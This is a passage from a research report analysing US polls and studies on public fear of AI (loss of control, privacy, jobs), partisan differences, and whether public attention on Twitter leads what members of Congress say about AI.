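- skepticism about technology, including the belief that it has become "dangerous and unmanageable"

Together with demographic traits and expected benefits from AI, these four outlooks accounted for 20% of the differences in support for government regulation. Without the influence of the outlooks, the model accounted for 8%. People who expected to benefit from AI were much more supportive of using it, but their support for regulating it differed little from other people's.

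People can also be wary of AI without wanting the government involved. The survey's older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit from AI and were less supportive of its use, but they also supported government regulation less. More respondents supported AI being "carefully managed" than being "regulated by the government". Two voters could share a mental model and a fear but disagree about what to do because one distrusts government.

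In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link between fear and policy views, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. The questions on perceived risk covered whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The policy questions covered slowing AI development and banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Demographic traits and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation in policy answers. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

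The researchers measured each link in standard deviations, a common unit for how much people's answers vary. Among people alike in the other respects, those who perceived one standard deviation more risk showed 0.59 standard deviations more support for bans and 0.49 more for slowing AI down.

These figures are far larger than anything in the Corion experiments, but they probably overstate how much fear changes policy views. The questions about risk and bans overlap in meaning, since someone who expects AI to cause human extinction has an obvious reason to want it banned. Both sets of questions also asked people how far they agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Finally, a general distrust of technology could make the same people fear AI and want it banned, even if the fear itself has little effect on their policy views.

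The survey's raw figures show little or no relationship between trust in government and support for regulating AI, and people who scored higher on the one question that asked directly about trust in governments were less supportive. Bullock and colleagues report that people who trust government are more supportive, but this link appears only after they account for trust in AI companies and in AI itself, which usually goes with trust in government. A voter who trusts the government but not the companies tends to want regulation, while one who trusts both may not.

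Support for bans was already high in 2023, when 63% of US adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). Many of the people who read the paragraph about Corion, the imaginary assistant, may therefore have already had a view on bans and found little reason to change it.

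Asking people to choose between policies avoids some of the problems with agree-or-disagree questions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals in December 2025. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it prioritized safety. This preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky or its effects on society as unpredictable.

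People preferred safety over innovation about equally strongly whether the proposals concerned AI at work, in policing or in war. People typically worry about surveillance when AI is used in policing, for example, and about the erosion of human control when it is used in war. Evidently, they don't need to imagine a runaway machine to want safety-first rules. But each proposal offered a general choice between safety and innovation, so the study doesn't show which danger people would want lawmakers to address first.

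Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs were less likely than others to put safety first. Most legislators fit that description, so they may need more persuading than the average voter.

### Does fear of runaway AI displace other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested, in three experiments with 10,800 people, whether warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm it already does. Some critics argue that they do. If people can only worry about so much, a voter who starts to fear loss of control may stop caring about privacy.

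The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

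Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on measures that varied by study: how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If fear of catastrophe displaced other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

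| Change in ratings of immediate harms after existential headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

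Six of the seven changes were increases, but only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for their many comparisons. The one decrease, in Study 2, is the best evidence for displacement, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

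A reply to the study on the forum LessWrong is titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The increase in Study 1 fits that view, because someone who hears that AI is dangerous in one way may become more suspicious of it in general. But most of the other changes were too small or uncertain to show that worries reinforce each other. The safer conclusion is that reading about catastrophe once doesn't make people much less concerned about present harms. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

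The result might also apply to privacy, but that is less certain. Hoes and Gilardi emphasize the immediate harms of bias, misinformation and job losses, and don't single out privacy.

Like Slovic's respondents, participants rated risks without having to choose among them, so the results can't predict which risk a voter would write to a legislator about.

### Why a legislature may differ

A legislature's time is much more limited than a voter's capacity to worry. A committee that can hold ten hearings on AI in a year might plan two on loss of control. If alarm about runaway AI leads it to hold five, that leaves five instead of eight for privacy, jobs and everything else. The committee may then hold fewer hearings on privacy even though neither its members nor their voters care about it any less.

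Such displacement is not inevitable. The committee could respond to alarm by holding fifteen hearings on AI and fewer on another subject. A single rule may also reduce both dangers, such as a requirement that AI assistants ask before sending anyone's personal data.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms has often been about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides it into three claims: that such talk feeds hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent in the debate, and leads AI companies to steer public discussion toward the future. To support any of these claims, critics would have to show that the effect occurs, that talk of existential risk causes it, and that it takes effort away from addressing present harms. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation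 could distract from present harms, but many people who warn of existential risk also care about those harms, which strengthens the case for oversight now.

All three effects can occur without voters becoming less worried about anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, therefore concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

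Britain's House of Lords called fears of an AI apocalypse exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Lawmakers who guard against this distraction may be less prone to it, but they may also be too quick to dismiss a real danger.

Fear of runaway AI may also put less pressure on legislators than its intensity suggests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate the warnings to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and policy groups, so they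 have a practical interest in finding messages that move people. If they are right, a voter who fears that AI will escape human control may be less likely to contact a legislator than one who fears losing a job to it.

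## Which AI risks do Americans rank highest?

Privacy and jobs usually come near the top when pollsters ask Americans to rate the harms AI could do. Most Americans also worry that AI could threaten human survival, but few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. None of the polls below reports a direct choice between privacy and loss of control. The ranking depends on which risks the pollster lists and whether people can pick as many as they like or only one.

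### Fear of AI and fear of people

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and public warnings from researchers. It found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

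At least four in ten adults (73% minus 33%) therefore feared for human survival without naming AI agents as their greater concern. Someone can think of AI as a tool and still fear extinction, for example if they expect terrorists to design a virus with it. So the share of adults who fear loss of control is probably below 73%, but it is above 33%, because that figure leaves out everyone who fears AI agents but fears people more.

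Many people who feared misuse more still wanted to regulate the industry, although the FrameWorks Institute worries that such people see little need for regulation. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so at least 38% of adults must have both feared misuse more and wanted these standards.

From September 24 to 28, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the government's priorities for AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that most people also considered the environment and economic growth highly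 important. About half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Neither account mentions privacy among the priorities people were asked about.

People rated each goal separately, so control and jobs could both get the top rating. "Human control" is also a vague goal that few people would reject.

One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his "No. 1 concern" was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He then mentioned *The Terminator*, so he could evidently picture AI as a killer robot but still worried most about self-driving trucks.

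### How wording changes the answer

Three other polls in 2026 asked about similar fears in different words. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* describes a survey of 2,177 adult citizens about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument.

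| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% |
| They worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos, reported by 商傳媒, October | 62% |
| They were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, February–March | 41% |
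| They thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | The Argument, reported by Jain, May–June | 27% |

Worry may have grown over the summer, which would explain part of the spread. But people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen even if they think it far from likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten has good reason to be concerned and would still call it unlikely.

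Question format also affects the results. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 48% agreed that AI is "likely to cause human extinction". People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably inflated that figure, since fear of extinction is unlikely to have fallen from 48% to 27% in three years of mounting warnings. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, but 37% said they opposed it when asked whether they did, for a total of 108%.

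Poll results vary widely even on whether AI is moving too fast. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that 59% of people thought so in a January Fox News poll, while *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported about half in September, and AP-NORC found 64% later that month. Differences in wording and in who took part probably explain this variation better than a rise, collapse and recovery in alarm within nine months.

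### Where privacy and jobs stand

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers the most areas of life. The center asked adults what type of impact AI would have on each of 13 areas over the next ten years. In June and July, 69% of 1,320 respondents expected a negative impact on "personal privacy and data security", and only 6% expected a positive one. Children's safety online ranked next at 61%, followed by jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). The center asked about seven of the areas only in February and March, and for each of those, fewer than half of respondents expected a negative impact.

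Voters gave a similar order in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 people. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. Privacy came first in both polls, but neither included loss of control, so the results don't show which of the two people would have ranked higher.

YouGov's survey on technology asked about both privacy and catastrophe. It found that 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 76% about government surveillance, and 41% about the end of the human race. This is the best evidence here that more Americans worry about privacy than about catastrophe. However, the questions covered all technology, including phones and cameras, not just AI, and people answered before the summer's incidents.

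Third Way's *Proceed with caution* found that 90% of voters were concerned about how technology companies handle their personal data. The think tank concludes that people worry more about their families, finances and personal information than about abstract risks such as the pace of AI development.

Ratings show how many people worry about a risk, while a forced-choice question shows how many worry about it most. The two can produce opposite rankings. Suppose ten voters all worry about privacy, and six of them worry even more about runaway AI. Privacy then ranks first in the ratings, ten to six, but runaway AI ranks first in the forced choice, six to four. So we can't tell from YouGov's ratings which risk Americans would choose if they had to pick one.

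Forced-choice results depend on how the pollster divides the options. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. If the pollster had merged the two electricity options, the combined option would have led job loss by 53% to 21%.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined several dangers in each answer option. Asked in October for their top two concerns, 44% of respondents picked "safety and security", ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. That option included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and "AI threatening humanity", so some of the people who chose it may have been thinking mainly of scams.

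Job loss ranks high among Americans' concerns about AI in almost every question format. *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all raised it as a top concern when the polling firm Change Research let voters answer in their own words. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer saw foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) as such a threat.

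### Who paid for the polls

Most of the autumn polls came from organizations that don't campaign on AI. Quinnipiac University funds its own polls, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Participant Privacy Notice*. The Associated Press and NORC paid for AP-NORC's July survey, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), and the September poll came from the same partnership. Reuters, The Economist and Fox News are news organizations that work with professional pollsters, and Fox uses both a Democratic and a Republican firm. Navigator advises progressives on messaging and Third Way promotes center-left policies, so both have political aims well beyond AI. The Sentience Institute does research but also urges policymakers to act on AI risk.

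The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns on AI and in 2023 organized an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. In its survey, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered people four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but many people who accept a pause when it is the only proposal may prefer a milder option when offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

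The September poll that Gold reported was conducted for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. AI ranked last of 13 issues among the 1,502 registered voters surveyed. This result is more believable because the group wants voters to care about AI and so had no motive to produce it.

### High concern, low priority

In an October Navigator poll, 21% of respondents chose AI as one of the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Far more chose inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) or health care (41%). In the same poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, so most supporters of regulation did not choose AI as a top-five issue.

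Jain reports that 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25% thought so without placing AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Among everyone else, 5% or 6% made AI a top issue. The figures are rounded, but even expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to voters' priorities.

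Jain's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". A voter who can choose only two issues, is behind on the rent and has a sick parent would use both choices on those problems rather than AI. People may also give low priority to a danger that seems distant or that they think no politician can prevent. According to 商傳媒, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI matters but is not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern.

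These rankings may also understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears losing a job to AI can choose "jobs and the economy", and a parent worried about chatbots may choose an issue to do with children, so neither answer is counted as concern about AI. Concerns about jobs are more likely to be missed this way than concerns about loss of control, which don't clearly fit under any of the traditional issues.

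Voters also need a reason to think one party would do better than the other. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted. In an earlier Fox News poll, in April, 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% chose the Republicans, so almost everyone appeared to have a preference.

After comparing voters with non-voters, the polling firm Verasight argues that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on legislators. It adds that Democratic primary voters are especially in favor of regulation.

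### What has changed since 2021

Trends are reliable only when pollsters repeat the same question, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI are rare. One of the longest series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
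|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed since. The 2021 result is not fully comparable with other years because that year's question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks.

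Alarm about AI may have grown less since 2023 than some claim. In that year's AIMS survey, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. But 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Excluding the uncertain respondents raises the AIMS figure to 60%, which removes most of the apparent increase.

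Worry about jobs has grown more clearly. Pew found that the share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share saying government was not doing enough to regulate AI also rose, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

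The sharpest rise was in the share of people who place AI among their top five issues, which went from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October in Navigator's polls. General pessimism did not rise with it. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives at 55% in March, and Quinnipiac's September poll put it at 53%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, that change could be chance. People may have started to consider AI more important without thinking much worse of it.

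Annenberg's researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, in early spring and summer 2026. The share who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Views of AI's overall impact on the country and of government regulation did not change significantly. Data centers are visible and local, and people can object to the noise or the electricity bill without having any particular idea of what AI is.

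### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the gap varies by subject. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wide gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called AI's risks "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll on September 18–21.

| View in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
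|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
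| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Data center construction should be limited (商傳媒) | 69% | 43% | 26 |

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking. His description best fits privacy, where the gap between the parties is smallest. It also fits human control, which Labow reports similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize. A legislator of either party could take up privacy or human control and most of their own voters would agree, at least while the goal stays this general.

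Concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. New evidence of danger would not by itself explain this difference unless conservatives heard less of it or trusted it less.

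Attitudes toward AI may depend partly on who is in power. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By August 2026, under Donald Trump, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the national average alone would not show the reversal.

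## Does public discussion of AI lead what members of Congress say about it?

Between 2017 and 2019, members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The main study of this pattern concludes that the public led Congress, but something else could have caused both groups to tweet more. The study also can't show whether the public influenced what members said about privacy or loss of control specifically, because it counts both as "ethics".

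Social media posts, unlike most poll answers, show what people bring up unprompted. Each post is also dated, so researchers can check whether attention to AI rises first among the public or among members of Congress.

### Five million tweets

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" from January 2017 to December 2019. He compared them with tweets about AI by members of Congress and with *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Only 1,477 of the roughly 1.1 million tweets members sent in those three years were about AI, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted ever mentioned it.

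Software then sorted the messages by keyword into three frames. Tweets containing "growth" or "invest" counted as innovation, those with "privacy" or "bias" as ethics, and those with "China" or "military" as competition. A message could fit several frames or none.

| | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 5,773 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
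| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's shares are high mainly because a long article has more chances than a tweet to include one of the words.

The 26 categories on the ethics list include privacy and consent, but also racism, misinformation, unemployment, the environment, safety and "human control". "Surveillance" is not on the list. A tweet about "AI-driven surveillance" would count as innovation because "driven" is on the innovation list, and a tweet about lethal robots that nobody can switch off would count as competition because "lethal" is on the competition list.

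Schiff checked the software by classifying 1,000 tweets from each group by hand. The software was usually right when it assigned a frame, but it missed 30% of the public's ethics tweets, compared with 5% of their innovation tweets. The missed ethics tweets could have hidden some of the public's influence on what members of Congress say about ethics.

He also searched more widely for congressional tweets than for public ones, using terms such as "facial recognition" and "deepfake". A senator's angry tweet about facial recognition therefore counted, while a voter's counted only if it included the hashtag.

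### Two ways to look for influence

The first of Schiff's two statistical methods is a regression with autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) errors. It tests whether members of Congress tweet more about AI in the same weeks as the public does. In most cases, Schiff compared week-to-week changes rather than weekly counts, because any two things that grew over those three years, such as AI tweets and house prices, could otherwise seem connected. The method also allows for surges that carry over into the following week. It can show that the two groups' tweeting rises and falls together, but not which group's tweeting changes first.

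The second method, vector autoregression (VAR), predicts each group's messages from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. If last week's public tweets improve the forecast of this week's congressional tweets, even after accounting for what Congress and the newspaper did last week, the public may be leading. This method can help show who moves first, but only if the response comes in a later week. If voters complain on Tuesday and a senator responds that Thursday, both fall in the same week, and the method can't show which came first.

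Neither method can rule out a cause that the model leaves out, such as a scandal that both groups heard about.

### What the numbers show

Schiff measured how many more AI tweets members of Congress sent when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation.

| Subject of the tweets | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 8% to 37% |
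| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 4% to 36% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | −5% to 31% |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | −18% to 25% |

The ranges follow from Schiff's published results. Those for ethics and competition include zero, so these results are not statistically significant. The percentages also depend on the baseline, which Schiff gives as 6.66 tweets a week. But 1,477 tweets over three years average about 9.5 a week, which would make the overall increase 16%.

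Schiff also ran the comparison in reverse and found that when members of Congress tweeted one standard deviation more about AI, public tweets rose by only 2.4%. He takes the difference between 22.4% and 2.4% as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress.

The percentages could differ this much even if neither group influenced the other. If a film about robots prompted two extra tweets from members of Congress and 700 from the public, that would be a 30% increase for Congress but only 2% for the public, who usually sent about 31,000 tweets a week. The statistical evidence for a link is equally strong in both directions, as expected from a method that only detects whether the two groups' tweeting rises and falls together.

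The second method seems to support Schiff's conclusion. Public attention explained 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention, while congressional attention explained almost none of the variation in public attention. The newspaper's coverage explained another 4–5% of the variation in congressional attention, leaving about 85% explained by neither the public nor the newspaper.

But the evidence on timing is weak. When Schiff used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the link with congressional tweets was no longer significant. The 9–10% estimate may therefore include changes that happened in the same week. When two groups change together, this kind of calculation usually attributes the shared change to whichever group the researcher lists first.

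Schiff argues that few outside influences would reach both the public and Congress without going through the media. In his data, the public did not tweet more about AI in weeks when the *New York Times* mentioned it more often, which makes it less likely that big news stories led both groups to discuss AI.

A more mundane explanation is that people who tweet about AI for work and people who run congressional accounts take the same holidays. Schiff counted AI tweets rather than AI's share of all tweets, so both counts would fall if people tweeted less over Christmas. He found no seasonal pattern, but three years of data may be too little to detect one.

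Schiff also examined members of Congress individually and again found a link for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. The effect sizes are hard to reconcile. A rise in public tweeting was associated with 1.10 extra tweets a week from all of Congress but 6.23 from the 306 members who tweeted most, even though the total for Congress includes those 306.

### Is ethics really different?

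Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress's discussion of AI innovation but not its discussion of AI ethics. The two estimated effects differ by only 0.2 tweets a week, or one tweet every five weeks from the whole of Congress. If the estimates are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.5 tweets a week either way. The public's influence on discussion of ethics could therefore be as large as its influence on discussion of innovation, or larger.

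It is a common mistake to conclude that two results differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Gelman and Stern's *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) describes this mistake. A blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Most researchers treat a p-value of 0.005 as very strong evidence and 0.2 as no evidence, yet two identical experiments could easily produce both by chance. Schiff's p-values, 0.015 for innovation and 0.149 for ethics, are closer together than that.

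The ethics frame combines privacy with safety, so if the public strongly influenced what members of Congress said about one but not the other, that would also look like a modest influence on ethics. Researchers could analyze the categories separately, but members sent only 413 ethics tweets in three years, or fewer than three a week, so most of the 26 categories would be empty in most weeks.

Both methods also miss slow changes, because Schiff removed long-term trends before looking for links. Tweets about ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Congress therefore probably didn't get its new interest in ethics from the people who used the hashtag. That interest could have come from advocates, experts or events, or from the wider public over several years. Mental models of AI may well change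 that slowly, and a study of weekly changes would miss their effect.

*Looking through a policy window*, a related study of the federal agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics had drawn attention to social risks. But policymakers mostly added those concerns to a strategy that still centered on economic growth and competition with other countries.

### Which part of the public?

Many people who use the hashtag "#AI" are enthusiasts or work in technology, so they don't represent voters as a whole. A hashtag search can also pick up companies advertising their products. Schiff acknowledges that the people in his data were probably younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than the general population. He defends using this data because people like this are also more likely to vote and contact their representatives.

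Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, compared several groups of citizens to find out whom Congress follows. They collected 651,116 tweets that members sent in 2013 and 2014, along with about 45 million from four groups of Twitter users:

- 25,000 people chosen at random
- 10,000 people who followed at least one major news outlet
- 10,000 Republican supporters, who followed at least three Republican members of Congress and no Democrats
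- 10,000 Democratic supporters, chosen in the same way

Software sorted the tweets into 100 topics by finding words that often appeared together. The researchers dropped the many nonpolitical topics, such as Valentine's Day and Thanksgiving, and merged duplicates, which left 46 political issues. None was AI, and the closest to privacy was the scandal over National Security Agency surveillance.

They then used the second of Schiff's methods, but with daily data and seven days of history, so they could see whose attention changed first within a week. They estimated how Congress would respond over the next 15 days if a group went from ignoring an issue to giving it 10% of its tweets for a single day. The figures in the table add up the extra attention on each day, so 3 points could mean an extra 0.2 points a day for 15 days.

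| Group whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| People chosen at random | 2 | 1.5 |

Members of Congress responded more to each group than that group responded to them. For example, Republican supporters' attention rose by only about 1 point after a similar shift in Congress. The news media's attention also predicted what members of Congress would discuss better than members' discussion predicted the media's attention.

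Barberá and colleagues found little evidence that Congress follows the general public. A ten-point jump in attention to one issue among people chosen at random would draw a response at least half as large as the same jump among a party's own supporters. But such a jump is unlikely in the random group, because most people rarely tweet about politics.

Schiff found that the public does lead, which he sees as partly contradicting their result. But the people in his data cared enough about AI to tag their tweets, so they are more like the people in the other study who follow the news than those chosen at random. Both studies are consistent with a Congress that listens mainly to people who already care about an issue.

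If members mainly follow their own supporters, differences between the two parties' supporters matter more than national averages. Members of both parties would hear similar views on privacy but different views on how serious AI's risks are overall. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that members' views were strikingly partisan by 2026, which fits this explanation, but party leaders could have caused the divide as easily as voters.

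Even daily data can fail to show who leads. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) tested whether British journalists' tweets predicted those of members of Parliament, or the reverse. The journalists clearly led on COVID, but each group's tweets predicted the other's on Ukraine, Brexit and the cost of living. Barberá and colleagues also call their analysis descriptive rather than causal. Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers decide what legislators read. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one such experiment with state lawmakers.

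### From tweets to laws

Politicians' tweets give a reasonable picture of which subjects they care about. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* reports that Peeters and colleagues found that politicians raised much the same issues on Twitter as in parliament and in the media.

Kelsey Shoub, a researcher at UMass Amherst, found that members of Congress use more polarizing language on social media than in newsletters and floor speeches. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) adds that the rhetoric rewarded on social media differs from the rhetoric that wins votes. A member who warns on Twitter that AI will escape human control may therefore be looking for attention rather than responding to voters.

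A tweet also takes almost no effort, and one or two extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress is a very small change. Neither Schiff nor Barberá and colleagues tested whether public attention led to hearings, bills or laws.

The factors that drive AI laws may differ from those that drive what lawmakers say about AI. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, a researcher describes a study of AI policies that US states adopted from 2018 to 2022. States were less likely to adopt these policies when inflation or unemployment rose, and more likely when Democrats controlled the whole state government. The researcher suggests that lawmakers didn't want voters to blame them for policies that seemed to threaten jobs. If so, public opinion can influence AI law even when the public isn't talking about AI.

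### Since ChatGPT

Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people were talking about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the news sites it studied published an average of 132 articles on AI per month before ChatGPT's release and 842 per month after it. Congress may respond differently now that most voters have heard of AI. It could pay more attention to the public, or the public could have less influence because many more companies and advocacy groups now lobby on AI.

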